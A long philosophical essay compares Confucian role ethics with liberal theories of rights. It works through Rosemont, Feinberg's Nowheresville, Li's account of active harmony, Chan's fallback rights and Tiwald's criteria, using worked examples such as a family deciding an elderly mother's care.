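In a hypothetical village of ten households, nine earn $50,000 a year each, and the tenth, a widow with a sick daughter, earns nothing. Letting the widow speak her mind and worship as she likes costs the other households nothing, but sending her daughter to school and to the doctor costs $18,000 a year. That is $2,000 for each of the nine, or about two weeks of work.

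One of the nine is a carpenter who believes he is an autonomous individual. He tells the widow that he will never interfere with her, but that his two weeks are his own. He may be kind enough to give her the $2,000 anyway. Rosemont would say that he is being charitable and is not recognising any right of hers. If the carpenter decides next year to spend the money on a boat, the widow has lost a benefit, but in his view he hasn't wronged her.

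This argument also counts against first-generation rights, because they cost money too. Suppose the village needs a constable and a part-time judge to protect people from burglary and assault, and they cost $9,000 a year. The widow cannot pay, so each of the other nine households pays $1,000, or about one week's work. If the carpenter may refuse to pay for her daughter's schooling because his time is his own, he may also refuse to pay for the constable who protects her. Few people who believe in individual rights would accept that. Once the carpenter agrees to work one week a year for the widow's safety, he can no longer object on principle to working for other people's rights, and he has to explain why one week for safety is justified but two weeks for a child's education are not.

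The American philosopher Henry Shue made this kind of reply famous in *Basic Rights* (1980). Rosemont cites the book in 1991 as a defence of the rights to both security and subsistence, but he does not discuss the reply there.

Rosemont partly anticipates this objection later, when he says he is asking what respect for rights demands of persons, not of governments. A private citizen can indeed respect the widow's freedom of speech by leaving her alone. But he can also respect her daughter's right to education by paying his taxes and then leaving her alone. He does not have to do the teaching or policing himself.

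Rosemont (2004), in *¿Democracia de quién? ¿Qué derechos?*, the Spanish translation of his essay for Shun and Wong's collection, identifies a "logical gap" between the premise that I am an autonomous individual and the conclusion that I have a right to a job. He is correct that the premise alone does not establish this right, but it does not establish a right to free speech either. To derive any right from a description of people, we need a further claim about what they owe each other. A liberal might say that autonomy is valuable and that everyone should have what she needs to exercise it. This would support schooling as directly as free speech, because a child who never learns to read will have few projects to choose from.

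Rosemont asks what free speech is worth to someone who is too sick to speak, or who never had the education to explain what is wrong. He imagines a single mother on the minimum wage in the South Bronx, who has the same right as the media owner Rupert Murdoch to buy a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. Murdoch could pay for it out of petty cash, while an ordinary person would have to sell a house. Rosemont also reports the Declaration's position that freedom and autonomy are "hollow" without second-generation rights. Any liberal could use that argument, because it starts from the value of autonomy.

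Many liberals agree to pay for schools and hospitals. Rosemont defines modern Western liberalism as support for a partial welfare state that does not conflict with protecting individual freedom from the state, and he says that only "a few" liberal theorists join libertarians in thinking that they need nothing beyond their civil and political rights. His complaint must therefore be that liberals are inconsistent when they agree to pay, not that they refuse. The alleged inconsistency depends on reading "autonomous" as "owing nothing to anyone without having agreed to it". Libertarians hold something like that view. Rosemont's former student at the Cato Institute thinks the conflict between individual freedom and social justice is still unresolved for libertarians, although he notes that even Hayek and Nozick accepted some public aid to the poor.

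Rosemont also has a political explanation of why second-generation rights do so badly, which could be true even if his logical argument fails. The richer people are, the more they have to lose from higher taxes. They can use their right to free speech to buy advertising and support candidates who call second-generation rights mere aspirations. They can also use their property rights. When American companies closed factories in the late twentieth century, some refused to sell them, even profitable ones, to the local town or union that wanted to keep production going, and the courts upheld their refusal.

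Anyone who cares about equality should take seriously Rosemont's claim that belief in autonomous individuals prevents people from sharing wealth, but his own figures suggest that he has blamed the wrong thing. He reports that 168 countries had ratified the UN's covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, that the United States was the only developed country that had not, and that in 2001 it ranked 24th out of 25 developed countries on a standard measure of poverty. Most of the countries above it share the philosophical tradition of Locke, Kant and Mill. If belief in autonomous individuals were enough to cause the problem, Sweden and France should have it too. His evidence fits better with a cause peculiar to American politics, such as the power of corporations and large donors.

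Rosemont also complained in 1991 that talk of rights makes some disputes impossible to settle. In the American argument over abortion, both sides say that basic rights are at stake, and neither can persuade the other. But appealing to roles instead would not obviously help. People who disagree about whether a fetus has rights would probably also disagree about whether a pregnant woman is already its mother, and about what a good mother in her position would do.

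### The Universal Declaration without the individual

In 1991 Rosemont came fairly close to rejecting the Universal Declaration. He described it as the work of people drawn overwhelmingly from the Western industrial democracies, who were proposing their own ideal as a standard for everyone. He also looked forward to an ethics that might do without the concept of rights. By 2004 his position had shifted somewhat. He says that there are now enough activists in every country to refute the idea that human rights are simply Western. In the later paper he also argues that Confucian role-bearing persons provide a better foundation than autonomous individuals for *all* the rights in the Declaration.

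His reasoning starts with the second generation. People who see themselves as members of families and communities already accept that they must help each other, so they do not experience the carpenter's two weeks as an intrusion. Rosemont finds support in Xunzi, who wanted the government to gather up people with disabilities, give them whatever work they could do, feed and clothe them, and make sure that none were left out. Xunzi also wanted it to look after orphans and widows. Rosemont compares this to modern job training and public health insurance, and remarks that nothing like it appears in the political works of Plato or Aristotle. (Xunzi is giving instructions to a ruler here, so the passage shows that the ruler had a duty to care for widows. It does not show that a widow could demand anything.)

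Rosemont argues that first-generation rights then follow easily. If I want you to flourish, he asks, why would I want to stop you from speaking, having friends, or worshipping in a way that I can see sustains you? He concludes that one can get from second-generation rights to first-generation ones, but not the other way round.

The father in Rosemont's example would let his daughter worship because he sees how much it helps her. Another father may want to stop his daughter from going to her new church because he wants her to flourish and is convinced the church is ruining her life. Freedom of religion protects her even if he never changes his mind. Rosemont supports civil and political rights "to the extent" that what they guarantee helps us flourish, but someone other than the daughter may judge whether her worship does.

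Confucian role ethics also has a gap like the one Rosemont finds in liberalism. The carpenter's roles give him duties to his wife, his apprentice and perhaps the widow next door, but they do not obviously require him to help pay for a hospital on the other side of the country. Rosemont responds that we should regard each other as fundamentally co-members of the human community. That would cover strangers, but people have this membership just by being human, whatever their family or country, and human rights are supposed to belong to them on the same basis. It is hard to see how Rosemont can rely on this membership while insisting that persons consist of their relations to *specific* others.

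Rosemont supports the protections that rights provide but rejects the autonomous individual as their justification. According to his former student's review for the Cato Institute, Rosemont praises the American Bill of Rights in his 2015 book, wishes that all governments were under similar constraints, and says that the gains in dignity from the idea of the autonomous individual "should not be lost". He also rejects the priority that Americans give to civil and political rights over economic ones, and the extension of individual rights to corporations. A social democrat could accept these last two points without changing her view of persons.

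It is uncertain whether the protections would still be rights if they rested on roles. A claim-right requires a duty owed *to* the person who holds it. Wanting someone to flourish is a good reason to let her speak, but one can have that reason without owing her anything. Rosemont says that members of a community have a binding obligation to respect each other's second-generation rights, which sounds like more than goodwill. But he does not explain whether someone could complain on her own behalf if the others failed to meet that obligation to her.

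### Whether a society is like a team

Craig Ihara uses a basketball example to reply to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that people without rights would lack self-respect. Any teammate may criticise a guard who fails to pass to the unmarked centre, which suggests that people might not need rights to hold one another to their duties. The centre surely keeps her self-respect even though she has no right to a pass. If teams can get by with duties, shared aims and mutual criticism, perhaps families and whole societies could too.

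The example works well because the pass is for the sake of the team. The centre doesn't need the ball for herself, and if the team loses, all the players lose together. By contrast, if nobody teaches the widow's daughter to read, the village may be a little poorer, but she is the one who will go through life illiterate.

Players have usually also chosen to join their team and agree on its goal, whereas nobody chooses to be born into a society, and its members disagree about religion, money and how to live. A player who thinks her coach is treating her unfairly can look for another team, which is much easier than finding another country or family.

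Basketball itself contains rights as soon as the players' interests conflict. A player fouled while shooting gets free throws, and a referee from neither team enforces this. Even between teammates, a slight change to the example gives a different result. Suppose the guard never passes to the centre because she dislikes the centre's religion. The team still suffers, and any player may still object that they are losing games. But now the centre seems to have a complaint of her own, which would remain even if the team won every game without her.

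Ihara could reasonably answer that a guard like this has stopped acting as a teammate, and that rights become relevant only because the practice has broken down. However, twelve teammates who train together every day will quickly notice when one of them is being frozen out, and they have an obvious reason to intervene, since they want to win. In a society of millions, most people will never meet the person being frozen out, and some may be better off if it continues.

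## Harmony as the social ideal and the place of choice

People who live by their roles still disagree, and a society without individual rights needs another way to deal with disagreement. The Confucian answer is harmony (he 和). In early texts the word often describes sounds that respond to each other. The *Book of Changes*, for example, uses it for young birds answering a crane that calls in the woods. The word also came to describe how people should live and govern together.

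### Harmony and sameness

Confucius says in *Analects* 13.23 that an exemplary person harmonizes without being the same as others, while a petty person is the same as others without harmonizing. He doesn't explain the difference, but the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, does in a story set in 522 BCE. *Mixing water with water* (2013), a post on the East Asian history blog Frog in Well, reprints the story in David Schaberg's translation. The Duke of Qi remarks that only his minister Ju is in harmony with him. Another minister, Yanzi, replies that Ju is merely the same as the duke.

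Yanzi compares harmony to a stew. The cook combines fish and meat with water, salt and plum vinegar, "compensating for what is insufficient and diminishing what is too strong". A good minister does the same with his ruler's decisions, pointing out any fault in what the ruler approves and any merit in what he rejects. Ju only repeats the duke's opinions, which is like seasoning water with more water and expecting someone to want to eat it.

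Suppose the duke wants a bridge and orders the farmers to build it in September, when they should be bringing in the harvest. Ju praises the plan. A merely obedient minister sees the problem and sends out the order anyway. A minister who wants a compromise halves the number of labourers, so that half as much grain rots and the bridge takes twice as long. Yanzi suggests building it in winter, when the farmers have less to do, so the duke gets his bridge and the farmers keep their grain. Harmony also differs from stability, because a court full of men like Ju could stay calm for years while the harvests rotted.

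Yanzi's method works best when someone can find a plan like the winter one. If the river is low enough for building only in September, either the duke or the farmers must lose something, and we cannot tell from the stew analogy which of them it should be.

The comparison is also limited because ingredients do not choose the recipe. Yanzi defends a minister's criticism because it improves the ruler's decisions, but the ruler still makes them. The common people appear only in the claim that good government leaves them without "the desire to struggle". The passage does not state that a farmer may object to the bridge, or that the duke would wrong Yanzi by refusing to listen.

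Confucians also limit how much difference they want. Confucius advises against planning with people who follow a different way. This advice is sensible for running a school, but less helpful in a country whose citizens follow many different ways and must still plan together.

### Active harmony

In *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, Chenyang Li (2020) builds a general theory of harmony on passages like these. Li thinks harmony requires parties who differ, and that their differences naturally create tension. The tension may turn into conflict, but it also gives them the energy to coordinate. The parties change as they make allowances for each other, and they have to keep adjusting because no arrangement stays harmonious by itself.

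Li calls this *active* harmony and contrasts it with *passive* harmony, in which people live peacefully side by side and leave each other alone. His example is a married couple who don't fight but have lost interest in each other. The Daoist philosopher Laozi recommended something similar for neighbouring countries, whose people would hear each other's roosters and dogs but never visit. Li considers passive harmony much better than war and a reasonable goal for two colleagues who cannot get on. Rosemont complains that we can respect people's civil and political rights by ignoring those people, which amounts to saying that these rights secure only passive harmony.

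Active harmony also requires equity, which for Li means that each party gets its due in the long run, so a couple need not divide everything exactly in half. What people are due also depends on their circumstances. In ancient times it included decent clothes, nutritious food and rest, and Li would now add holidays and travel. The theory relies heavily on equity to distinguish harmony from domination, in which one party controls another by force or the threat of bad consequences. But Li admits that deciding what each party is due is one of the greatest challenges for social harmony. For example, a husband who leaves all the housework to his wife may sincerely believe that both are getting their due.

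Domination can be hard to see. Li thinks Ju agrees with the duke out of fear, although the duke never threatens him, and calls this "soft" domination. The *Zuozhuan* passage gives no motive for Ju's behaviour, and Frog in a Well takes him for a "toadying suck-up" instead. Whether Ju is frightened or ambitious, the duke's power over his career is enough to explain why Ju never offers him a different opinion. Li adds that this also harms the duke, who remains trapped in his own biases.

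Wong (2025), in *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State*, likewise finds room for disagreement and contest in the early Confucian ideal. David Wong thinks that people also need to value accommodation to keep their disagreements from destroying their harmony. Accommodation helps with disputes that nobody can resolve, because people can accommodate a neighbour's religion without expecting either side to change its mind.

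### Fingarette on choice

Li says that active harmony needs freedom, yet some of the best-known interpreters of Confucius deny that he had any concept of choice. Fingarette made the claim in his 1972 book, in a chapter called "A Way without a Crossroads". Confucius talks constantly about the Way (dao), a word that also means a road. Fingarette pointed out that he never mentions a crossroads where a traveller must choose between two roads, although the image could easily include one. In the *Analects* a person either follows the Way or strays from it, and straying does not mean choosing a second road, just as a pianist who plays wrong notes has not chosen a different sonata.

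On this reading, people become good by learning the Way well enough to see what it requires, and they learn it largely through ritual. Fingarette's example is a handshake, in which I put out my hand, you put out yours, and we greet each other without either of us giving an order or deliberating. Chan (2026), in *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, reports the common criticism that Fingarette neglects the mind and moral autonomy. Chan nevertheless thinks Fingarette got something important right by showing how people might act ethically without an inner, autonomous mind directing them.

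One passage in the *Analects* comes close to presenting a choice between ways of life. Confucius is travelling and sends a disciple to ask two ploughmen where to cross the river. The ploughmen are recluses, and one advises the disciple to withdraw from the world as they have. Confucius answers that he "cannot run with the birds and beasts", and asks whom he should associate with if not other people. Fingarette could say that Confucius doesn't treat the recluses' life as an option, because he says he *cannot* live that way. But the recluses do live that way, and Confucius gives a reason for not joining them. Fingarette is probably right that the *Analects* has no theory of choice, but its compilers probably did recognize that people make choices.

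### Freedom as an achievement

Rosemont goes as far as Fingarette and says that, strictly speaking, Confucians "don't make choices at all". He imagines a grandmother who asks her grandson for a shoulder rub. A grandson who has to calculate whether it would increase total happiness, or even think about it, is not admirable. A good one simply rubs her shoulders, because years of family life have trained his sense of what is appropriate.

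Rosemont thinks Confucians can become free. He calls freedom "an achievement term", meaning that people attain it rather than start with it. They begin to become truly free only when they *want* to fulfil their obligations and enjoy both helping others and being helped. Fluency in French is an achievement in this sense, since nobody becomes fluent merely by being left alone. The model is Confucius, who says in *Analects* 2.4 that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds.

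A woman who resents every visit to her father, but goes because she would feel guilty otherwise, is at odds with herself. If she comes to enjoy the visits, she is freer in one way, though her obligation is the same. Li gives the example of an amateur and an experienced climber left alone in uncharted mountains. Nobody interferes with either of them, but the experienced climber can do far more with her freedom. However, Li describes Confucian freedom as "choosing the good", which is hard to reconcile with Rosemont's statement that Confucians do not choose.

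The grandson's case is also unusually easy. His grandmother wants one thing, it takes him ten minutes, and no one else needs him. If his small daughter were crying in the next room, he would have to think about whom to attend to first, and we would not admire him less for it. Rosemont himself says that people must make their obligations their own and "modify them as needed". Someone who modifies an obligation has to compare it with an alternative, which looks a lot like choosing.

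A more serious problem is that people can want to fulfil obligations they should never have had. Mencius's bride, whose mother tells her never to disobey her husband, might come to want nothing more than to obey him. On Rosemont's account she seems to have achieved freedom. He would surely deny this, since he condemns sexism and wants to revise women's traditional roles. But then wanting to do one's duty is not enough for freedom, and he needs a separate test of whether the duty is fair.

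In Ames and Hershock's *Confucianisms for a Changing World Cultural Order* (2018), the Korean philosopher Lee Seung-Hwan distinguishes negative liberty, or freedom from interference, from positive liberty, or mastery of one's own desires. A person can have either without the other, and Lee wants both. He warns that a society which pursues only self-improvement and communal harmony risks totalitarianism, and that virtue without rights can easily become "spineless compliance". The bride has plenty of self-mastery but lacks protection if she ever wants something else.

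### The will that nobody can take away

Confucians who dislike Fingarette's conclusion often cite *Analects* 9.26. Confucius says there that an enemy can capture the commander of a great army, but nobody can take away the will of even a common man. The word for will, zhi (志), is the one he uses when he says he set his heart on learning at fifteen. He also says, in 12.1, that becoming ren depends on oneself and not on others. So in the *Analects*, Confucius does honour people who commit themselves to something and persist despite pressure, and he does not reserve this ability for the educated or powerful.

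The *Zuozhuan* gives an example just before the soup conversation. While hunting, the duke summons his gamekeeper by waving a bow. The gamekeeper does not come, so the duke has him arrested. The gamekeeper explains that earlier dukes used a bow to summon officers and a leather cap to summon gamekeepers, and that he did not dare to answer a signal meant for someone else. The duke releases him, and Confucius praises the gamekeeper for keeping to his office.

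The gamekeeper has a will of his own in one sense, because he risks punishment by a duke for what he thinks is right. But he did not decide for himself what a gamekeeper should do, and he refuses the summons for the sake of his role. This kind of autonomy is steadfastness, whereas many liberals also include choosing what sort of life to lead and revising that choice later. A gamekeeper who wanted to become a musician would need this further kind of autonomy, which *Analects* 9.26 does not obviously offer.

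Confucius also says that nobody *can* take away a man's will, which is different from saying that nobody *may* try. A prisoner might keep his will through ten years of solitary confinement. The line gives us a reason to admire him, and perhaps to respect him, but it does not imply that his jailers owe him anything.

### Three siblings and their mother

A family decision shows more clearly what harmony might offer that voting and individual entitlements do not. An eighty-four-year-old widow has had a fall and can no longer live alone. She could stay in her own home with a live-in carer, move into a nursing home, or move into her daughter Lan's spare room. The first option costs the most and the last costs the least.

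Her daughter Mei promised her that she would never have to go into a nursing home. Her son Jun earns little and worries about the cost. Lan nursed their father through his last illness, mostly by herself, and is afraid of having to do it again. They rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | Own home | Lan's house | Nursing home |
| Jun | Lan's house | Nursing home | Own home |
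| Lan | Nursing home | Own home | Lan's house |

If Mei, Jun and Lan vote for their first choices, each option gets one vote. If they compare two options at a time, the majority preferences form a circle. Mei and Lan prefer their mother's own home to Lan's house, Mei and Jun prefer Lan's house to the nursing home, and Jun and Lan prefer the nursing home to their mother's own home. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides where their mother lives.

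Most votes do not produce a cycle like this. Voting is quick, gives each sibling equal weight and shows who disagreed. But it ignores how strongly people feel and why, and here it would let Mei and Jun outvote Lan about her own spare room. It also leaves out their mother unless they give her a vote.

They could instead start from what each person is entitled to decide. Their mother decides whether to leave her home, as long as she understands the decision. Lan decides who lives in her house. Each sibling has to contribute an equal share of the remaining costs, and no more than a third. This protects Lan from becoming the carer just because she has a spare room and did it last time, and it prevents anyone from moving their mother against her will. However, equal shares are much harder on Jun than on Mei, who earns four times as much. If Lan says no and Jun can't afford his share of a live-in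 carer, their mother may reluctantly agree to the nursing home. They would all have acted within their rights without anyone asking Lan what she was afraid of.

A harmonizing process would begin with that. Over several weekends the four of them talk, and Lan admits she wouldn't mind living with her mother but dreads the nights and being left alone with the work. Their mother says she cares less about the house than about her Thursday card game. Mei realizes that her promise was about nursing homes and never required keeping their mother in this house. They agree that their mother will move in with Lan for three months. Mei will pay for a night carer, Jun will cook and take over at weekends, and someone will drive their mother to her card game. After the three months, they will all decide again.

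Lan now prefers an option close to the one she ranked last, because the others have changed what it would involve. A compromise would have left everyone's wishes unchanged and given each person part of what they wanted, perhaps by sending their mother to each place for four months a year. The trial period also fits Li's view that people have to keep renewing harmony.

This is the best of the three outcomes, but I have made it easy by giving the siblings patience and goodwill. Their mother might fall again while they are still talking. Lan might also agree only because she is tired of everyone looking at her as the selfish one, and she would say the same words if she had been persuaded. If she knows that she can refuse and the others will still speak to her, we have more reason to believe that she has changed her mind. The siblings can therefore combine the methods by talking first, while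 treating Lan's house as hers to offer, and voting only on what remains unsettled.

### The political misuse of harmony

When the pressure on Lan comes from family, people can at least see who is applying it, but in a state, the people who apply the pressure may also decide what counts as harmony, and can then call anyone who objects a source of discord.

In the mid-2000s, under Hu Jintao, the Chinese Communist Party made a "harmonious society" one of its main goals. Hu's description of it included democracy, the rule of law and fairness, as well as stability and order. Meanwhile, censors kept deleting criticism from the internet, and users began to joke that their posts had been "harmonized". When censors blocked that word too, users wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Chinese. Li reports that "having been harmonized" now means having become a victim of the government's machinery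 of domination. In *The Confucian Counsellor*, Dellios and Ferguson (2024) use the word with similar irony when they warn against using AI to "harmonize" and control society.

The joke shows that a government can adopt the language of harmony without allowing the disagreement that Yanzi thought harmony required. It does not prove that Confucian ideas cause censorship, since governments with no interest in Confucius have also censored their critics in the name of the people, the nation or public safety. The misuse of harmony is not only modern. According to *Harmony as an Ethical and Political Idea* (2019), Chinese political thought about harmony often treated the ideal community as static, something to preserve, while artists and independent thinkers who valued personal harmony often came into conflict with the state.

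Confucians can reply that a government which silences its critics produces sameness, as Ju did for the duke. Li makes this reply forcefully, saying that people must "rise up against domination" when it undermines harmony, even if this causes disharmony for a while. This is a convincing interpretation of the soup passage, but a censor can quote the passage too. Yanzi's cook diminishes "what is too strong", and the censor may say that he accepts differences and is only removing a flavour that would ruin the soup.

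To decide between them, we need signs that people can observe without first agreeing on what harmony is. The most direct sign is whether objections ever change decisions. Yanzi's court would have a record of plans that the duke altered after a minister criticized them, and Ju's would have none. We can also check what happens to the critics. If the officials who objected to a dam last year have since lost their jobs, their colleagues' support for this year's dam is weak evidence that they agree with it.

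Silence is harder to interpret, because contented people and frightened people may both say nothing. A secret ballot or an anonymous survey helps tell them apart. If 95 per cent of a town's residents support a new factory at a public meeting but 40 per cent support it anonymously, the support at the meeting mostly reflected what people thought it was safe to say. Comparing the two results would reveal soft domination even if no official had ever made a threat.

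Li's requirement of equity suggests looking at who gives way over a longer period. Lan may reasonably give way about her spare room, but if she also gave way about their father's care and the family holidays, the others should not be proud of how well they get along. Whether people leave is also informative. In a story from the *Book of Rites* that Li retells, Confucius meets a woman at the foot of Mount Tai whose father-in-law, husband and son have been killed by tigers. He asks why she does not move away, and she answers that the place has no oppressive government. Still, the fact that nobody leaves proves little if the border is closed.

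A government that controls the newspapers, the surveys and the border can fake nearly all of these signs. Someone outside its control has to be able to count the votes and publish the results safely, even when they embarrass the government. Li draws a similar conclusion from the weakness of Confucius's hope for a benevolent king who would choose not to abuse his power. He says Confucians today should use democratic means to prevent domination instead of relying on benevolent rulers.

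## Rights as a fallback in liberal and Confucian thought

Many liberals think that rights within a family should stay in the background. For example, Lan can refuse to have her mother live with her, and the family's talks go better because everyone knows this, even if nobody mentions it. Some Confucians agree that people should turn to rights only when affection, custom and virtue have failed. The two groups recommend much the same behaviour at home, so finding where they disagree takes some care.

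### Nowheresville

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) asks whether good people need rights by imagining Nowheresville, a world much like ours except that hardly anyone has rights. He makes its people as kind and sympathetic as human nature allows, then adds familiar practices one at a time, each without rights.

People in Nowheresville have duties, but only as things they must do, not things they owe to each other. Motorists stop at red lights because the law requires it. If a driver runs a light and hits another car, he has disobeyed the law, but the woman in the other car has no complaint of her own against him. Masters like to reward servants who work especially well. The servants are grateful for a reward, but they don't feel wronged if they don't get one.

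Feinberg lets the people of Nowheresville make promises, sign contracts and marry, but they owe what they promise each other to God, or to a single ruler who holds all the rights. He found something like this in religious tracts that say "it takes three to marry". A husband there who breaks his vows wrongs God but not his wife. Feinberg compares this to the attitude of a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will gladly apologize to his father, who has punished him, but he hates apologizing to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

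According to Feinberg, the people of Nowheresville most obviously lack the practice of claiming. They may use force or trickery to get what they want, but they "do not think to leap to their feet and make righteous demands". Claiming something is more than stating a fact. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting for him, can claim it. Jones can also forgive the debt, which the bystander cannot do.

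Feinberg thinks people need to be able to make claims in order to respect themselves. Having rights lets us "look others in the eye" and feel that we are in some basic way anyone's equal. He suggests that human dignity may simply be the recognizable capacity to make claims. If he is right, Nowheresville, his imagined world without rights, is worse than our world, even though its people are kinder.

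The step from claims to self-respect is the easiest to doubt. In Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a philosophy teacher asks why being able to criticize others would not be enough for self-respect, and Ihara makes a similar point in *Are Individual Rights Necessary?* with the example of a basketball team. A wife in a slightly improved Nowheresville could tell her husband that he was behaving disgracefully, but so could her sister or the postman. She could not release him from a promise, because he never owed it to her. Being able to criticize him gives her no special say in how he treats her. She can probably respect herself without that say, since she may be proud of being a good doctor or daughter. But something seems wrong with a marriage in which her husband can settle the matter with God and never has to answer to her.

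Feinberg's remark about dignity also goes too far. Newborns and people with advanced dementia cannot claim anything. Others can make claims for them, but it would be odd if that were the only reason they had dignity.

Confucian role obligations are less strange than the obligations in Nowheresville, Joel Feinberg's imagined world without rights. A Confucian son who neglects his father surely fails his father, not just Heaven. Confucian politics is closer to Nowheresville, since Xunzi's ruler might have a duty to support widows without owing it to them.

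### When affection ends

Feinberg's argument is ambitious because the people of Nowheresville are so reliably kind. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the more ordinary fact that affection sometimes fades. The American philosopher Justin Tiwald quotes Waldron's argument, from a 1988 article, in *作为“备用机制”的儒家权利* ("Confucian rights as a 'fallback apparatus'"). Waldron agrees that affection, not law, should hold a marriage together, but he still wants couples to have legal rights and responsibilities, so that each partner knows what they can rely on if, unhappily, they have no other way left to deal with each other.

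Suppose a woman gives up her job to bring up three children, and after fifteen years her husband leaves her for someone else. She needs money and somewhere to live. She could tell him that a good husband would provide them, but he no longer wants to be her husband. They are also unlikely to agree about what is fair, and she cannot wait until they do. If the law already entitles her to part of the house and his pension, she does not have to depend on his goodwill.

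Waldron says something similar about his grocer, who treats him as a friend, lets him pay later when he needs to, and orders small things Waldron likes. The grocer does this as long as he trusts that he could recover his money if Waldron abused their friendship.

The right to recover the money can affect the grocer's decision even if he never uses it. Imagine that he charges each customer $50 for food that cost him $40. If one customer in four never pays, every four customers cost him $160 and bring in $150, so he would be foolish to offer credit. If the possibility of a lawsuit reduces the number who never pay to one in twenty, every twenty customers cost him $800 and bring in $950. He can now afford to be friendly to people he hardly knows. (A lawsuit over $50 would hardly be worth his time, so with small debts he probably relies more on gossip and on customers wanting to come back. The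 right matters more when a debt is large or the customer may leave town.)

On Waldron's view, rights let people take a chance on a friend or a spouse, because they won't lose everything if the relationship goes badly. This matters most to whoever has less power, such as a wife with no income and a bad husband.

### Chan's fallback rights

Joseph Chan reaches a similar conclusion from the Confucian side. In HKU Bulletin's *Breaking the Impasse* (2013), he explains that people in an ideal Confucian society have no need to assert their rights, because they behave virtuously, and rituals and moral norms guide them to care for and respect each other. Confucians turn to rights when people have set virtue and ritual aside and their relationships have broken down.

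Chan gives the example of a mother who reads her daughter's letters to find out more about her life. A Western daughter might immediately object that her mother had no right to read them. A Confucian daughter would start by telling her mother that she could simply ask if she wanted to know what was going on. Chan calls this "a gentle reminder rather than an assertion of rights". But he thinks rights are relevant when a husband abuses his wife.

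The Confucian daughter's answer is better because it tells her mother how to get what she wants without putting her on the defensive. But it may only be a kinder way of making the same claim. If her mother ought to ask, the daughter can presumably decline to tell her. If the mother replied that she would rather keep reading the letters because she learned more from them, she would have missed the point, and the daughter would have to say that the letters were hers. The example is good evidence about how people who love each other should talk, but it doesn't show that the daughter has no right to her letters until their relationship gets worse.

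Chan wants rights to play a larger part between citizens and the state, where his advice is to "hope for the better, prepare for the worst". Officials and citizens are not close, so they have less affection to rely on, and officials have much more power.

Chan does not share Feinberg's aversion to Nowheresville, an imagined society without rights. Li (2017), in *Education as a Human Right*, reports Chan's view that such a society would not be undesirable in itself, but that people are unlikely to achieve it, or at least to sustain it for long. If two towns had both gone a century without anyone being mistreated, and only one had rights, Feinberg would prefer the town with rights, while Chan would apparently have no reason to prefer it except as protection in case people began to mistreat each other.

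Chan also keeps his list of human rights short. It includes freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest, equality before the law, a fair trial, and freedom of assembly and association, but no social or economic rights. He argues that the law can protect civil and political rights more easily than social and economic ones. He also thinks that Confucians already have plenty of reasons to make sure people are fed and housed, but have tended to leave too much power with their rulers. Chan therefore uses rights to make up for the tradition's weaknesses, which is nearly the reverse of Rosemont's approach of basing them on its strengths.

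Li finds nothing especially Confucian about this list and says that, on rights, Chan is "unmistakably a liberal". He would add education, because Confucians have always seen it as the foundation of a good society and because uneducated people cannot properly use their other rights. He also points out that the law can protect it. In 1993, for example, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that education is a fundamental right under the state constitution. Li seems to be right by Chan's own standards, because a fallback should protect people who can't wait for others to become virtuous again, and a girl who misses four years of school while her village argues about the cost may never make them up.

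Zhao's 2015 doctoral thesis, *A Confucian Conception of Rights and Its Applications to Practical Issues*, builds on Chan's idea and proposes rights to elderly care, to compassionate leave, and to a form of informed consent that involves the patient's family. Elderly care fits well as a fallback right, since an elderly parent needs it only if their children neglect them. Family consent is harder to fit, because hospitals would presumably ask for it routinely, even when nothing had gone wrong in the family.

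### Lawsuits in the *Analects*

Chan finds support for his position in *Analects* 12.13, where Confucius says that in hearing lawsuits he is no different from anyone else, and that what matters is to prevent lawsuits altogether. As Tiwald explains, Chan takes Confucius to be a realist who knew that people might not live up to his ideals in his lifetime, and who accepted litigation for cases where they fell short. Ihara replies that this shows only that we need lawsuits when there is a use for them. Confucius does not say there that people already have rights they could take to court.

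Tiwald thinks this reply is unfair to Chan, because a law can be useful without anyone using it. It can serve as an unspoken bargaining chip, or remind people of their duties. He cites the *Kongzi jiayu*, a collection of stories and sayings about Confucius that has less authority than the *Analects*. In it, Confucius, as a minister in Lu, establishes laws but does not use them, because there are no wicked people. Li doubts that this happened, but he notices that the writer could have said Confucius governed too well to need laws, and instead described an ideal government that still has them ready.

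This is good evidence that some early admirers of Confucius believed in fallback *laws*. But Li takes the laws in the story to be penal ones, and Nowheresville has those too. A law can punish robbers without giving their victims any claim against them. Lawsuits look like more promising evidence of rights, because litigants usually want something for themselves. But a judge could order whatever he thought would restore peace between the two sides, without asking what either was entitled to.

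### Tiwald's challenge

Tiwald mainly asks whether the remedies that Confucius and Mencius accepted were rights. He begins with a man who supports his younger brother's education. Ideally, the man does this out of love and custom. If he starts to think about his brother's rights, he weighs their separate interests against each other and sees his help as something others might force him to give. Confucians think both thoughts harm the relationship.

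Many liberals share the Confucian preference for love over rights at home, so this preference cannot be what separates Confucians from liberals. Waldron shares it, and Rawls thought families lose something valuable when their members make a point of appealing to principles of political justice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people sometimes need to appeal to rights, but that when they do, moral discussion has often broken down.

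Tiwald suggests that Confucians and liberals differ over why rights are valuable. For Confucians, the value of a right depends almost entirely on what it remedies, such as cruelty or neglect, while for liberals like Waldron, having the right is worth something in itself. This account of liberals describes Feinberg well but is less convincing about Waldron, because the grocer in Waldron's example seems to value his right for protecting him from loss and letting him be generous.

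The other difference concerns what a right is. People sometimes call something a right when they only mean that it is especially important, as a mother's medical care matters more than her children's summer camp. The early Confucians could easily accept rights of this kind. A remedy based on rights in the full sense, Tiwald argues, has three features:

1. **The holder may claim it on her own behalf.** Tiwald makes an exception for groups. Certain members of a Taiwanese family, for example, might claim the assets of the family business for all of them.
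2. **Her claim binds others to respond.** It gives them a real reason to protect or provide what she claims, though other reasons may sometimes outweigh it.
3. **She claims it *as* a right.** A student might ask the government to pay for her degree because the country needs people who speak her unusual language. She is then appealing to the country's needs, not to anything it owes her.

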